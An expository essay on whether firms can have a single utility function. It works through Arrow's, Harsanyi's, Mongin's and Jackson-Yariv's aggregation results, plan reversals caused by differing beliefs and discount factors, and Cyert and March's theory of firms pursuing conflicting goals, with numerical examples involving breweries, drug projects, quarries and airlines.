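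- It produces a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails to produce a transitive ranking for the three directors. Points systems produce one, but they break the third condition. Suppose five directors each give two points to their favourite plan, one to the next and none to the last. Three rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two directors change their ranking to B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

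Arrow's rules use only rankings. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that letting directors also report the strength of their preferences doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between people. Choosing Harsanyi's weights raises the same problem. The two theorems are compatible because Harsanyi took one set of members with given preferences and showed what form a consistent group preference must have, whereas Arrow looked for a rule that would work for every set of members. A company can escape Arrow's result by adopting a common measure, such as how many dollars each director's department would pay for each plan, but departments with large budgets will then count for more.

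Arrow's theorem shows that every voting rule meeting the other conditions would fail for some combination of rankings, but an actual board may never have such a combination. If its members differ only in how much weight they put on pollution, for example, majority voting never produces circular preferences, however many plans they consider, because the median director's weight decides every vote between two plans. The economist Duncan Black described a more general condition in 1948. If the plans can be ordered along a line, such as from small to large, and each director likes a plan less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction, majorities among an odd number of directors never form a circle. The three directors above don't meet this condition, because it requires a middle plan that nobody ranks last, and each of their plans is somebody's last choice.

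### Agreement for contradictory reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees about the probabilities, since all the members face the same lotteries with known odds. Business decisions rarely come with known odds, and directors disagree about next year's demand at least as often as they disagree about the company's purpose.

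Suppose Nora and Otto own a brewery, and a supermarket chain offers them a contract. If national sales of craft beer rise next year, the chain will pay for a large plant and the brewery will become a mass producer. If sales don't rise, the brewery will sell the chain its bottling line and serve only local pubs. Nora wants mass production and thinks there is an 80% chance that sales will rise. Otto wants to stay local and puts the chance at 20%. Each owner assigns a utility of +10 to the outcome they want, −15 to the other, and 0 to carrying on as before.

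Nora's expected utility from signing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Otto's is also 5, because he is 80% sure of getting what he wants. But whichever way sales go, one of them gains 10 and the other loses 15, so the equally weighted sum of their utilities is −5 whatever the probability of each outcome. A company that maximised this sum would turn down a contract that both its owners want to sign.

Different weights could solve the problem for this particular contract, but a genuine compromise between the owners would still fail on others. Suppose the company put the chance of rising sales at 60%, between the two owners' figures, and on balance preferred mass production. Suppose also that there is a lottery draw, unrelated to beer, that everyone gives a 75% chance of success. Under contract X, the brewery goes into mass production if sales rise and the draw succeeds, and otherwise goes local.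 Under contract Y, it goes local if sales rise and the draw succeeds, and otherwise goes into mass production.

1. Nora puts the chance that both things happen at 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. She prefers X, which gives her a 60% chance of mass production, while Y gives her 40%.
2. Otto puts it at 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. He prefers X too, because it gives him an 85% chance of staying local.
3. The company puts it at 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. It wants mass production, which is more likely under Y, so it prefers Y to X against the wishes of both owners.

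A similar pair of contracts exists for any probability between 20% and 80%, and for a company that prefers to stay local. To respect every unanimous preference, the company has to adopt both the forecast and the goal of a single owner.

Two general results extend this. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form a common belief from their members' beliefs and common values from their members' values, and then maximise expected utility. They proved that if such a group must adopt any belief its members share and never choose something that everyone likes less than an available alternative, its beliefs must be those of a single member. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) assumed only that the group has some probabilities and some utility function of its own.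 He showed that if its members' beliefs and values differ enough, respecting their unanimous strict preferences makes one of them a dictator. In the same case, the group cannot satisfy a stronger Pareto condition, under which one member's preference also decides when the others are indifferent.

In one respect these findings are a bigger problem for firms than Arrow's theorem. A board might never have rankings that make its votes cycle, but Mongin's result is about one given set of people, so it applies to any board whose members differ in the required way.

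It therefore matters whether a company should respect such agreements. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the agreement of people like Nora and Otto is no argument for what they agree on. His example is a poor country whose inhabitants all want a bridge to a richer neighbour, some because they expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life and others because they expect it not to. In his view, an outside observer can learn what to do only from people's reasons, and here the reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the inhabitants' agreement doesn't support building it. Mongin also shows that such cases are not rare, since in the standard theory any two people with different probabilities and opposite rankings of some pair of outcomes will agree in this way about infinitely many choices.

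### Ways out

Gilboa and colleagues share Mongin's suspicion of such agreements. In their example, two gentlemen prefer a duel to no duel because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They propose that a group should have to follow its members' shared indifference only when the members agree on all the probabilities involved. A group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The impossibility then disappears, and a brewery that gave its owners equal weight would decline the contract. However, the theorem does not determine the weights, and without further conditions it even allows one member to have all the weight.

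Agreement on probabilities can also mislead, as Mongin shows with balls drawn from an urn. Suppose instead that two accountants each check one of a company's two ledgers. Errors occur in only 1% of ledgers, but any error in one ledger would exactly cancel an error in the other. Each accountant finds an error and reports a 99% chance that the company's total is wrong, because the other ledger is probably fine. A board that hears both reports should conclude that the total is right, as the accountants would if they talked to each other. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise this problem in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* against Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which would have the board accept the accountants' shared estimate. They add that anyone who knew the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would know enough to pool their information instead.

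How to average beliefs is also disputed. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group should combine values by adding and beliefs by multiplying if it is to stay rational as evidence comes in. If one director gives odds of 9 to 1 that a merger will succeed and another gives even odds, the ordinary average of their probabilities is 70%, whereas Dietrich's method gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The ordinary average can lead a group to reverse its plans later.

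Pivato and Tchouante prefer to settle values and beliefs separately, because values are an ethical question and beliefs are a question of evidence. To find the group's values, they look at gambles whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their other beliefs are very different. Nora and Otto disagree about next year's beer sales, but both would give about a 50% chance that the last digit of the sales figure will be even. If the group follows its members' preferences whenever they all agree about such gambles, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, but its beliefs aren't determined. The company can then get its forecasts from whoever forecasts best.

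All these proposals suit an outside planner, or a board with the power to overrule its members. They are less convincing as descriptions of a firm whose owners make the decisions. Nobody at the brewery can stop Nora and Otto from signing a contract they both want. If they sign whenever they agree, no compromise between their utility functions and beliefs will describe what the brewery does.

Relaxing the requirement of expected utility doesn't help much either. In *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) considered a wide class of rules for choosing under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation was impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

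Another reply is to let one person decide. This is less troubling in a company than in a state, and companies routinely leave decisions to a chief executive. The company then has a utility function if its chief executive does, but that function doesn't combine different people's objectives, and it may change with each new appointment. Taking forecasts from one person and values from several doesn't solve the problem either. If the brewery used Nora's forecasts and gave equal weight to both owners' values, the contract would still be worth −5, and the company would still reject it even though both owners want it.

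The remaining option is to limit how much members differ. According to *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), an earlier version of Mongin's paper, the stronger Pareto condition can hold if the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities, or in special cases in between. If they have the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If they have the same utilities, the group can keep the shared utility function and average the forecasts, because a plan that looks better under every member's forecast also looks better under the average. An investment fund whose partners all want the highest expected return can therefore have one utility function however much they disagree about the oil price. The brewery can do the same only if Nora and Otto come to want the same kind of brewery.

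## How disagreement about beliefs and timing makes a firm reverse its plans

An investment fund whose partners share a goal and average their forecasts has consistent preferences on any given day. But its preferences on Monday may conflict with its preferences on Friday, even if each partner's own preferences stay consistent over time. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and later reversing it even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened since. A company that cancels a product after a bad market test isn't dynamically inconsistent if it always meant to cancel in that case.

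### A board that drops its own plan

Suppose a drug company has two directors, Ruth and Sam, who have equal influence and both want as much profit as possible. A new project costs $44 million. If the drug fails an early trial, the company will sell the project for $40 million. If the drug passes, the company can either sell the project for $50 million or continue. If it continues, it gets $100 million if the drug works and nothing if it doesn't, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%.

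Ruth thinks the trial is easy and proves little. She gives the drug an 80% chance of passing, but only a 20% chance of working if it passes. Sam thinks the trial is hard and reliable, so his figures are 20% and 90%. The board averages their beliefs:

1. Ruth puts the chance that the drug passes and then works at 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Sam puts it at 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The average is 17%.
2. The average chance of passing is 50%.
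3. The board's chance of success after a pass is therefore 0.17 ÷ 0.5 = 34%, and it plans to sell.
4. The drug passes. Ruth now gives it a 20% chance of working and Sam gives it 90%, just as they said they would. The average is 55%, so the board continues.

Neither director has changed their mind. In step 3, Ruth's opinion of what a pass would mean counts four times as much as Sam's, because she thought a pass was four times as likely. In step 4, the board goes back to equal weights, so Sam's opinion counts for more than it did in the plan.

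Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017), in *Ambiguity and the corporation*, built a general model of this situation, in which the members of a group have the same utility function and receive the same information but start with different beliefs. They decide whether to invest in a project and, after a signal about its prospects, whether to continue. The group decides as if it were one person whose beliefs are a weighted average of the members' beliefs, with constant weights that reflect each member's influence. Such a group is typically dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it may not carry out the plans it made earlier.

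The reversal can also stop a good project from starting. The table shows the drug project's value, in millions of dollars, under each policy for the period after a pass.

| Policy after a pass | Ruth's estimate | Sam's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 48 | 42 | 45 |
| Continue | 24 | 50 | 37 |

Ruth and Sam would each invest $44 million if given control of the later decision. The board would also invest if it could count on selling. But it foresees that it will continue, which makes the project worth only $37 million on average. It therefore turns down a project that each director would have accepted if in charge.

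Garlappi and colleagues describe two remedies. One is trade among the members, in which whoever values the project most takes over the firm. Sam could buy Ruth's shares for a little more than they are worth without the project, then invest. In the model, this trade can lead to too much investment. If the project cost $49 million, Ruth would reject it even with full control, but Sam would still buy her out and go ahead.

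The other repair is to sell outsiders a security that changes the members' payoffs so that they agree about what to do later. For example, the company could sell the right to everything above $55 million if the drug works. Continuing would then be worth 0.9 × 55 = $49.5 million to Sam, so he, like Ruth, would want to sell after a pass. The security would sell for very little, since nobody would expect it to pay out, but it would let the board rely on its plan. Sam bears the cost, because he thinks the project is worth $42 million under that plan, which is less than its price.

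### When directors vote

The problem can also arise without averaging. Suppose Ruth and Sam vote instead, and both must agree before the company invests or sells. Sam would refuse to sell after a pass, so Ruth values the project at $24 million and votes against it at the start.

Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2019), in *Belief Polarization and Investment*, show how this works in larger groups. Suppose four directors disagree about how fast a project's income will grow, and both investing and later abandoning the project need three votes. The pessimists will want to abandon the project first, but the company will keep it until the third most pessimistic director agrees, so the two most pessimistic directors expect the company to hold on too long. If opinions are far enough apart, those two vote against investing, which is enough to block it.

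In that model, the company must invest immediately or never. Under simple majority rule, an odd number of directors with different beliefs avoids the problem because the median director decides both votes. Giving some directors a veto can bring the problem back. In *Group-Managed Real Options*, Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022) also let the group choose when to invest. They found that groups of any size then invest later than a single owner would, and reject some projects that most members would take on if acting alone. No "median" member's preferences reproduce the group's decisions.

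These results are theoretical. Garlappi and colleagues suggest that they could explain why diverse boards make different decisions from uniform ones, a pattern other researchers have attributed to differences in caution, overconfidence or culture. But a correlation between diversity and investment would fit any of these explanations. A sharper test would need directors' private forecasts before and after a piece of news, along with the board's original plan. The models also assume that members can't resolve a disagreement by trading, which is more realistic for directors than for shareholders of a listed company.

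### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

The drug company could avoid the reversal by changing its directors' weights after the trial. Ruth had put the probability of a pass at 0.8 and Sam had put it at 0.2. The board multiplies their equal weights by those numbers and rescales them to add up to one, which gives Ruth a weight of 0.8 and Sam 0.2. The board's estimate of the chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 34%, the same as when it made its plan, so the company still sells.

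Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that something like this is unavoidable when the members' goals differ as well. He considered two parties, such as companies or states, who build a machine to act for both. Suppose they want a policy that can't be changed to make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. The machine must then evaluate each party's interests using that party's beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

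In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't carry out this bet, and whatever the weights are, at least one of them expects less than 27.

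The brewery that Nora and Otto own is in the same position. With fixed equal weights, it would want to escape the supermarket contract once beer sales rose and mass production was due, because Otto would lose more from mass production than Nora would gain. But if each owner's weight is the probability they gave to rising sales, mass production scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, and the brewery honors the contract.

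One can still describe such a brewery as a single expected-utility maximiser, though a strange one. Critch shows that it behaves as if it were unsure whether it lived in a world where Nora's forecasts and goals are both right or one where Otto's are. If Nora forecasts well, she therefore gains influence over the brewery's goals, even though predicting beer sales has nothing to do with whether mass production is desirable. Critch concedes that mixing facts and values like this looks like a mistake, but argues that the owners would agree to it in advance because each expects to win.

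Sam has less reason to agree. His influence over the drug project falls to a fifth when he is most confident in it. It would have risen to four fifths if the drug had failed the trial, but then there would have been nothing left to decide. He would rather have no project than one the company is sure to sell. Critch acknowledges that his condition alone doesn't guarantee each party as much as it could get without an agreement. He also notes that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Ruth would have such a reason if claiming to be 99% sure that the drug would pass gave her more control after it did.

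The theorem applies only to parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Sam had seen laboratory data that Ruth hadn't, she ought to revise her forecast instead of betting against him. Pitis (2023) raises a related objection, in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, to a similar bargain that Desai, Critch and Russell proposed in 2018. When whoever acts for the group knows more than its members, the bargain produces worse results than acting on the better information would. If the company's chief scientist knows how reliable the trial is, the directors should adopt her figures.

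Dietrich's method of multiplying beliefs instead of averaging them also prevents the reversal. If the drug passes its trial, Ruth's odds that it works are 1 to 4 and Sam's are 9 to 1. These combine to 3 to 2, or 60%, whether the board combines their beliefs before or after the trial, so the board plans to continue after a pass and does. But the method can lead the board to act against the judgment of both directors. Ruth and Sam put the chance that the drug passes and works at 16% and 18%, while multiplying their beliefs gives about 25%. The board would therefore pay $20,000 for a ticket that pays $100,000 if the drug passes and works, although both directors would consider the ticket overpriced.

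### Owners with different amounts of patience

A firm can also reverse its plans even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose Iris and Leo are equal partners in a quarry. Iris values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and Leo values it at 50 cents, so their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The quarry can have $10 million now or $13 million next year, and the partners add up their valuations of each option and choose the one with the higher total.

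Taking $10 million now scores 10 + 10 = 20, and waiting a year for $13 million scores 11.7 + 6.5 = 18.2, so they take the money now. If the same choice is five years away, $10 million in five years scores 10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 6.2 and $13 million in six years scores 13 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) = 7.1, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. But when the fifth year arrives, they will face the first choice again and take the $10 million.

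Iris always prefers the $13 million, and Leo always prefers the $10 million. Five years ahead, Leo values either payment at about 3% or less of its face value, so the choice barely affects his total and Iris's preference prevails. As the date approaches, the choice matters more to him.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a group that maximizes any weighted sum of its members' utilities is more impatient about the near future than about the distant future if the members get the same utility from a given year's payment but have different discount factors. Economists call this pattern present bias. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its total valuation of a payment t years away is proportional to 1/(1 + t). Economists call this formula hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe people who keep putting off saving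 or exercise.

The quarry could adopt one discount factor between its owners', such as 0.7. This works for single payments, since the quarry will always take the $10 million, but it fails for longer streams of payments. Suppose a proposal would add $48,000 to this year's income, take $140,000 from next year's and add $100,000 to the following year's.

- Iris values the change at 48,000 − 0.9 × 140,000 + 0.81 × 100,000 = +$3,000.
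- Leo values it at 48,000 − 0.5 × 140,000 + 0.25 × 100,000 = +$3,000.
- A quarry with a discount factor of 0.7 values it at 48,000 − 0.7 × 140,000 + 0.49 × 100,000 = −$1,000.

The quarry would reject something both its owners want. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalises this. Suppose all the members care about the same stream of payments over more than two periods, and each adds up discounted utilities. Suppose also that the group's utility function is smooth, matches the members' ranking whenever they all agree, and ranks streams the same way regardless of when the streams begin. The group must then use one member's discount factor, and if no two members have the same one, that member is a dictator. Like Mongin's result about beliefs, this holds for any single group.

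Voting doesn't help either. The median director settles every vote on pollution, but may not when directors discount the future differently. Jackson and Yariv show this with an example of three members whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. Here it is with income in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Income in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
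| B | 110, 40, 160 | 110 | 170 | 310 |
| C | 120, 40, 130 | 120 | 172.5 | 290 |

The first and third members prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. The median member prefers A to B but loses that vote because the most and least patient members both dislike A's even spread of income. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), concludes that all non-dictatorial voting methods lead to intransitive decisions over such streams.

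Fisher's argument implies that this affects fewer firms than it might seem. If Iris and Leo could both borrow and lend at 10%, $13 million next year would be worth $11.8 million today, and they would both want to wait. The theorem matters more for owners who can't borrow against the firm's future, or for managers who care about results during their own tenure.

Some experimental evidence on timing comes from *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), in which Jackson and Yariv asked volunteers to choose payments for other people. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three successive periods, and each recipient had a different exchange rate for cash. For a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. Three quarters of the volunteers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.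 About a third chose as if simply adding up the recipients' payoffs, and the rest also tried to limit inequality.

The experimenters used tokens to control everyone's patience, so the inconsistency came from combining other people's preferences. But no time passed between the periods, and each volunteer decided alone, whereas real boards argue, bargain and write down their plans. The experiment therefore supports the claim about combining preferences better than any claim about real boards.

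### Holding the firm to its first plan

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's theorem requires the group to judge the future in the same way at every date, as well as to be consistent. Without that extra requirement, the quarry can keep to its plans by multiplying each owner's weight by that owner's discount factor every year and rescaling the weights so they sum to one. Iris and Leo start with equal weights, which become 0.64 and 0.36 after one year and about 0.95 and 0.05 after five. The quarry then values $13 million a year later at about $11.4 million, so it waits as planned.

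This is the same procedure as Critch's, with discount factors in place of probabilities. In both cases, the new weights preserve the importance each member gave to the later situation when the group made its plan.

In exchange, Leo loses nearly all his influence within five years. Whether this is unfair depends on how we measure his welfare. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to giving each owner a constant weight and counting their lifetime utility from the first year. On that measure, Leo had an equal say and chose to use it on the early years. If we instead measure his welfare by how he now values the rest of his life, he has almost no say. His preferences can't settle which measure is right, because they are the same on both.

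Millner and Heal think it often makes sense for a fixed group to stick to its plans, but less so when one generation decides for the next. Many firms resemble the second case because their owners change. If Leo sold his half of the quarry in the fifth year to someone equally impatient, a plan made before the buyer arrived would give them a 5% say, and they would presumably want a lower price.

Pitis reached the same rule by a different argument. He imagines an agent that combines two objectives, work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the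 three outcomes.

He proved that no rule for combining objectives with different discount factors can prevent this in general if the rule depends only on the present situation and must be indifferent between two options whenever all the objectives are. The agent has to remember something about its past, and it is enough to remember the weight each objective has left after the discounting so far. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. A firm that followed this rule would have a utility function, but the function would depend on the firm's history as well as its possible future gains.

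Strict consistency makes the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis calls this a strong case against using it to settle long-term plans, since people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He suggests letting the old weights fade gradually towards current ones. In his example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten days, so that it comes to value an occasional day of play. By the first day's standards, full commitment to the first plan is worth 3.200 and no commitment is worth 2.635. If the old weights fade by 2% a day, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.198, almost as much as full commitment.

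## How firms decide when their goals conflict

Pitis's agent alternates between work and play because it can calculate which mixture scores best. Cyert and March thought that companies also alternate between goals, but that nobody in them does the calculation. Greve (2023), in *Structuring the situation*, reviews their theory and the research that grew out of it. The theory describes a firm's decisions roughly as follows:

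1. Senior managers give each department a goal of its own, such as a production cost or a market share, and accountants measure the results at regular intervals.
2. Each goal has an aspiration level, the result that managers treat as good enough. They adjust it over time in light of the firm's past results and those of similar firms.
3. While results stay above that level, nobody looks for improvements. When they fall below it, the responsible department looks for a remedy, starting with changes close to the problem and to what the firm already does.
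4. The department considers remedies one at a time and adopts the first that seems good enough.

None of these steps requires anyone to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. If the sales department's discounts reduce the profit margin, the firm deals with the margin once it falls below the aspiration level set for it. Sales and margins still conflict, but the firm rarely has to address both at once.

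### A factory that changes back and forth

Suppose a company makes washing machines. It wants each one to cost at most $300 to produce, and it wants customers to return at most 20 in every 1,000 as faulty. It knows of two ways to inspect the machines.

| Inspection | Cost per machine | Returns per 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $296 | 30 |
| Thorough | $306 | 15 |

The company starts with light inspection. Too many machines come back, so the quality manager introduces thorough inspection. That pushes the cost above $300, so the production manager goes back to light inspection. If each change costs $200,000 in retraining, the company has spent $400,000 and is using the same inspection method as before.

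If nothing else has changed, no fixed trade-off between cost and quality would produce this behaviour. Thorough inspection costs an extra $10,000 per 1,000 machines and prevents 15 returns, or about $667 per return. A company that would pay more than that to prevent a return should always inspect thoroughly, and one that would pay less should always inspect lightly. A company that would pay exactly that much has no reason to spend $200,000 on a change.

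The same back-and-forth might make sense if the company's circumstances differed each time it changed course. For example, buyers may judge the company by the machines it made over the past few years. A company that cares only about long-run profit might then inspect lightly while its reputation is good and thoroughly after its reputation slips. An outsider who saw only the changes in inspection couldn't tell which kind of company it was.

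Settling for the first good-enough remedy can also be interpreted in two ways. Suppose an engineer suggests a third method that costs $299 per machine and leads to 19 returns. The company adopts it and stops looking, although an automatic test rig would have cost $290 per machine and led to 12 returns. If the managers knew about the rig, no sensible trade-off would explain their choice, because the rig is better on both goals. If they didn't know about it, stopping may have been reasonable, since looking for better methods also costs money.

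Some companies openly pursue their goals one at a time. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) gives the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Komatsu concentrated on quality in the early 1960s to catch up with its American rival Caterpillar, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expansion abroad. It returned to cutting costs in the late 1970s and began widening its product range in the early 1980s. The second round of cost-cutting came during a global slowdown, so this history could also fit a company with a single long-run objective.

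### Insurers and airlines

Greve counts well over 200 studies that test Cyert and March's theory. Most look at profitability and find that companies whose profits fall below the aspiration level tend to make changes, such as spending more on research, launching products or forming alliances. In the best-supported version of the theory, profitability is a "master switch" that sets off changes throughout the company.

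This evidence is weaker than its volume suggests for deciding whether firms have one objective or several. A company that cared only about profit would also search harder for better methods when its rivals earned more, because the gap would suggest that such methods exist. Studies of two goals are more useful but rarer. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, noted that no empirical study of how firms divide their attention had covered more than two goals.

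In *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) studied general insurance companies. He proposed that managers compare their company's size with that of its peers and form an aspiration level for size as well as for performance. He found that insurers below their aspiration level for size grew more, and that the effect was stronger when they were meeting their performance goals. This is consistent with managers attending to performance first and turning to size once performance is good enough. However, growth costs money, so an insurer with a fixed trade-off between profit and size might also wait until it could afford to grow.

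Less profitable airlines seem to react more strongly to serious accidents than profitable ones, even though replacing aircraft is expensive. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied how airlines around the world changed their fleets after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline that replaces a model with a poor safety record usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits.

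Gaba and Greve explain the result by arguing that managers give priority to the goal that seems more important for the firm's survival, and an unprofitable airline is less likely to survive a scandal. Consistent with this, less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell their aircraft when press coverage of those aircraft was at its worst. If attention simply went to whichever goal the firm was missing, an airline missing both its profit and safety goals would have had more to distract it from safety than one missing only its safety goal.

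This explanation makes the airlines look more like single agents than the theory of separate goals does. Suppose an accident raises a profitable airline's chance of failing from 1% to 2% and an unprofitable one's from 10% to 20%, and replacing the aircraft would undo the increase. If failure would cost either airline $1 billion, the replacement is worth $10 million to the profitable airline and $100 million to the unprofitable one. Airlines with the same utility function would then react differently because their situations differ. The result is still hard to generalise. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006), a study of shipbuilders, points out that researchers disagree about whether falling below an aspiration level makes managers take more risks or fewer.

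Evidence on the accidents themselves fits limited attention better. Peter Madsen examined the records of all large American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports his finding that accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when profits were well above or below them. A fixed trade-off between profit and safety does not obviously explain why safety would be worst near a target. Madsen suggests that managers may unconsciously pay less attention to safety when profits are close to the target. But if their bonuses depend on reaching it, they also have a reason to cut corners when a small saving would make the difference.

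### When every goal has to improve

Jensen predicted that managers with several goals would end up confused. In 2002 Marshall Meyer, who studies how companies measure performance, wrote that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal built a computer simulation to find out how a firm could function with many goals and no way to convert them to a common scale.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a firm that makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided among four departments. Either answer to a decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1 to each goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions. In each period, a department considers reversing one decision and does so only if the change wouldn't lower the firm's performance on any goal. They ran the simulation for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times.

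In the simplest version, the effects of one decision don't depend on the others. A firm with one goal improved from the starting level of about 0.5 to 0.66. A firm with two goals reached only 0.58 on average, and a firm with eight didn't improve.

A short calculation shows why. Reversing a decision has a 1/2 chance of helping any one goal, so it has a 1/4 chance of helping both of two goals and a 1/256 chance of helping all of eight. When the reversal does help a goal, it raises that decision's contribution by 1/3 on average. A firm with G goals should therefore end up near

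0.5 + (1/2)ᴳ × 1/3,

which is 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight.

The simulated managers stop changing anything, rather than becoming confused as Jensen expected, and this can leave the firm worse off by its own standards. Suppose one proposal would add 3 points to profit and take 1 from safety, while another would take 1 from profit and add 3 to safety. The firm rejects both, although adopting both would have added 2 points to each goal. A firm that put any fixed positive weights on profit and safety would have adopted at least one of the proposals.

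Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of narrowing the managers' attention. They gave the whole firm one goal and ignored the rest, divided the goals among departments, or gave the whole firm one goal at a time and changed it at intervals. All three did better than pursuing every goal at once, even by a measure that counted all the goals. With four goals the three methods worked about equally well, and with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best.

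When a firm took its goals in turn, its overall performance fell sharply at each change because it gave up some of its progress on the previous goal, much as a company's costs rise when it shifts its focus from cost to quality. Changing goals too often left little time to make progress on any of them. But when the goals tended to conflict, taking them in turn worked better than sticking to one.

If managers can't weigh their goals against each other, these results give them a reason to behave as Cyert and March described. But Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that managers can't, based on research on individuals, rather than showing it. They acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if managers could reduce all the effects of a decision to one number. There is some evidence from real companies that goals interfere with each other. Obloj and Sengul found in 2020 that performance on a measure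 improves when a firm makes it a goal, but declines as the firm pursues more goals at once.

### One firm, one standard?

A firm with one utility function should apply the same standard to all its decisions. Investment decisions are a good test because many companies use an explicit discount rate, here meaning the lowest return they will accept on a new project. *Corporate Discount Rates*, by Gormsen and Huber, sets out the textbook rule that a firm that wants to maximise its value should set this rate equal to its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the average return that the firm's lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each group has put in.

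In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber collect the discount rates and costs of capital that managers mention in conference calls. They find that changes in the cost of capital take many years to affect discount rates, which leaves large gaps between the two. The gaps are wider in firms that face little competition and in firms with financial or organisational constraints. Gormsen and Huber also find that growing gaps can account for the puzzlingly low level of American investment in the first two decades of this century.

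Suppose a firm's cost of capital is 8% but it requires a 15% return from its projects. It will turn down a project that costs $100 million and returns $112 million a year later, although the project is worth 112 ÷ 1.08 = $103.7 million today. Rejecting such projects is strong evidence against the view that firms maximise their market value, but much weaker evidence against the view that they have a utility function, because a firm that demands 15% from every project is applying a consistent standard.

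Applying the same standard across a firm can itself lead to bad decisions. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, studied conglomerates, companies with divisions in several industries. (WACC stands for "weighted average cost of capital".) Investors require a higher return from a risky business than from a safe one, so each division should have its own discount rate. Suppose the right rate is 6% for a company's electricity network and 12% for its oil exploration business. If head office applies 9% to both, it will reject a network project that returns 8% and approve an exploration project that returns 10%. If each project requires $100 million and pays off after one year, the first decision forgoes about $1.9 million in value and the second loses about $1.8 million.

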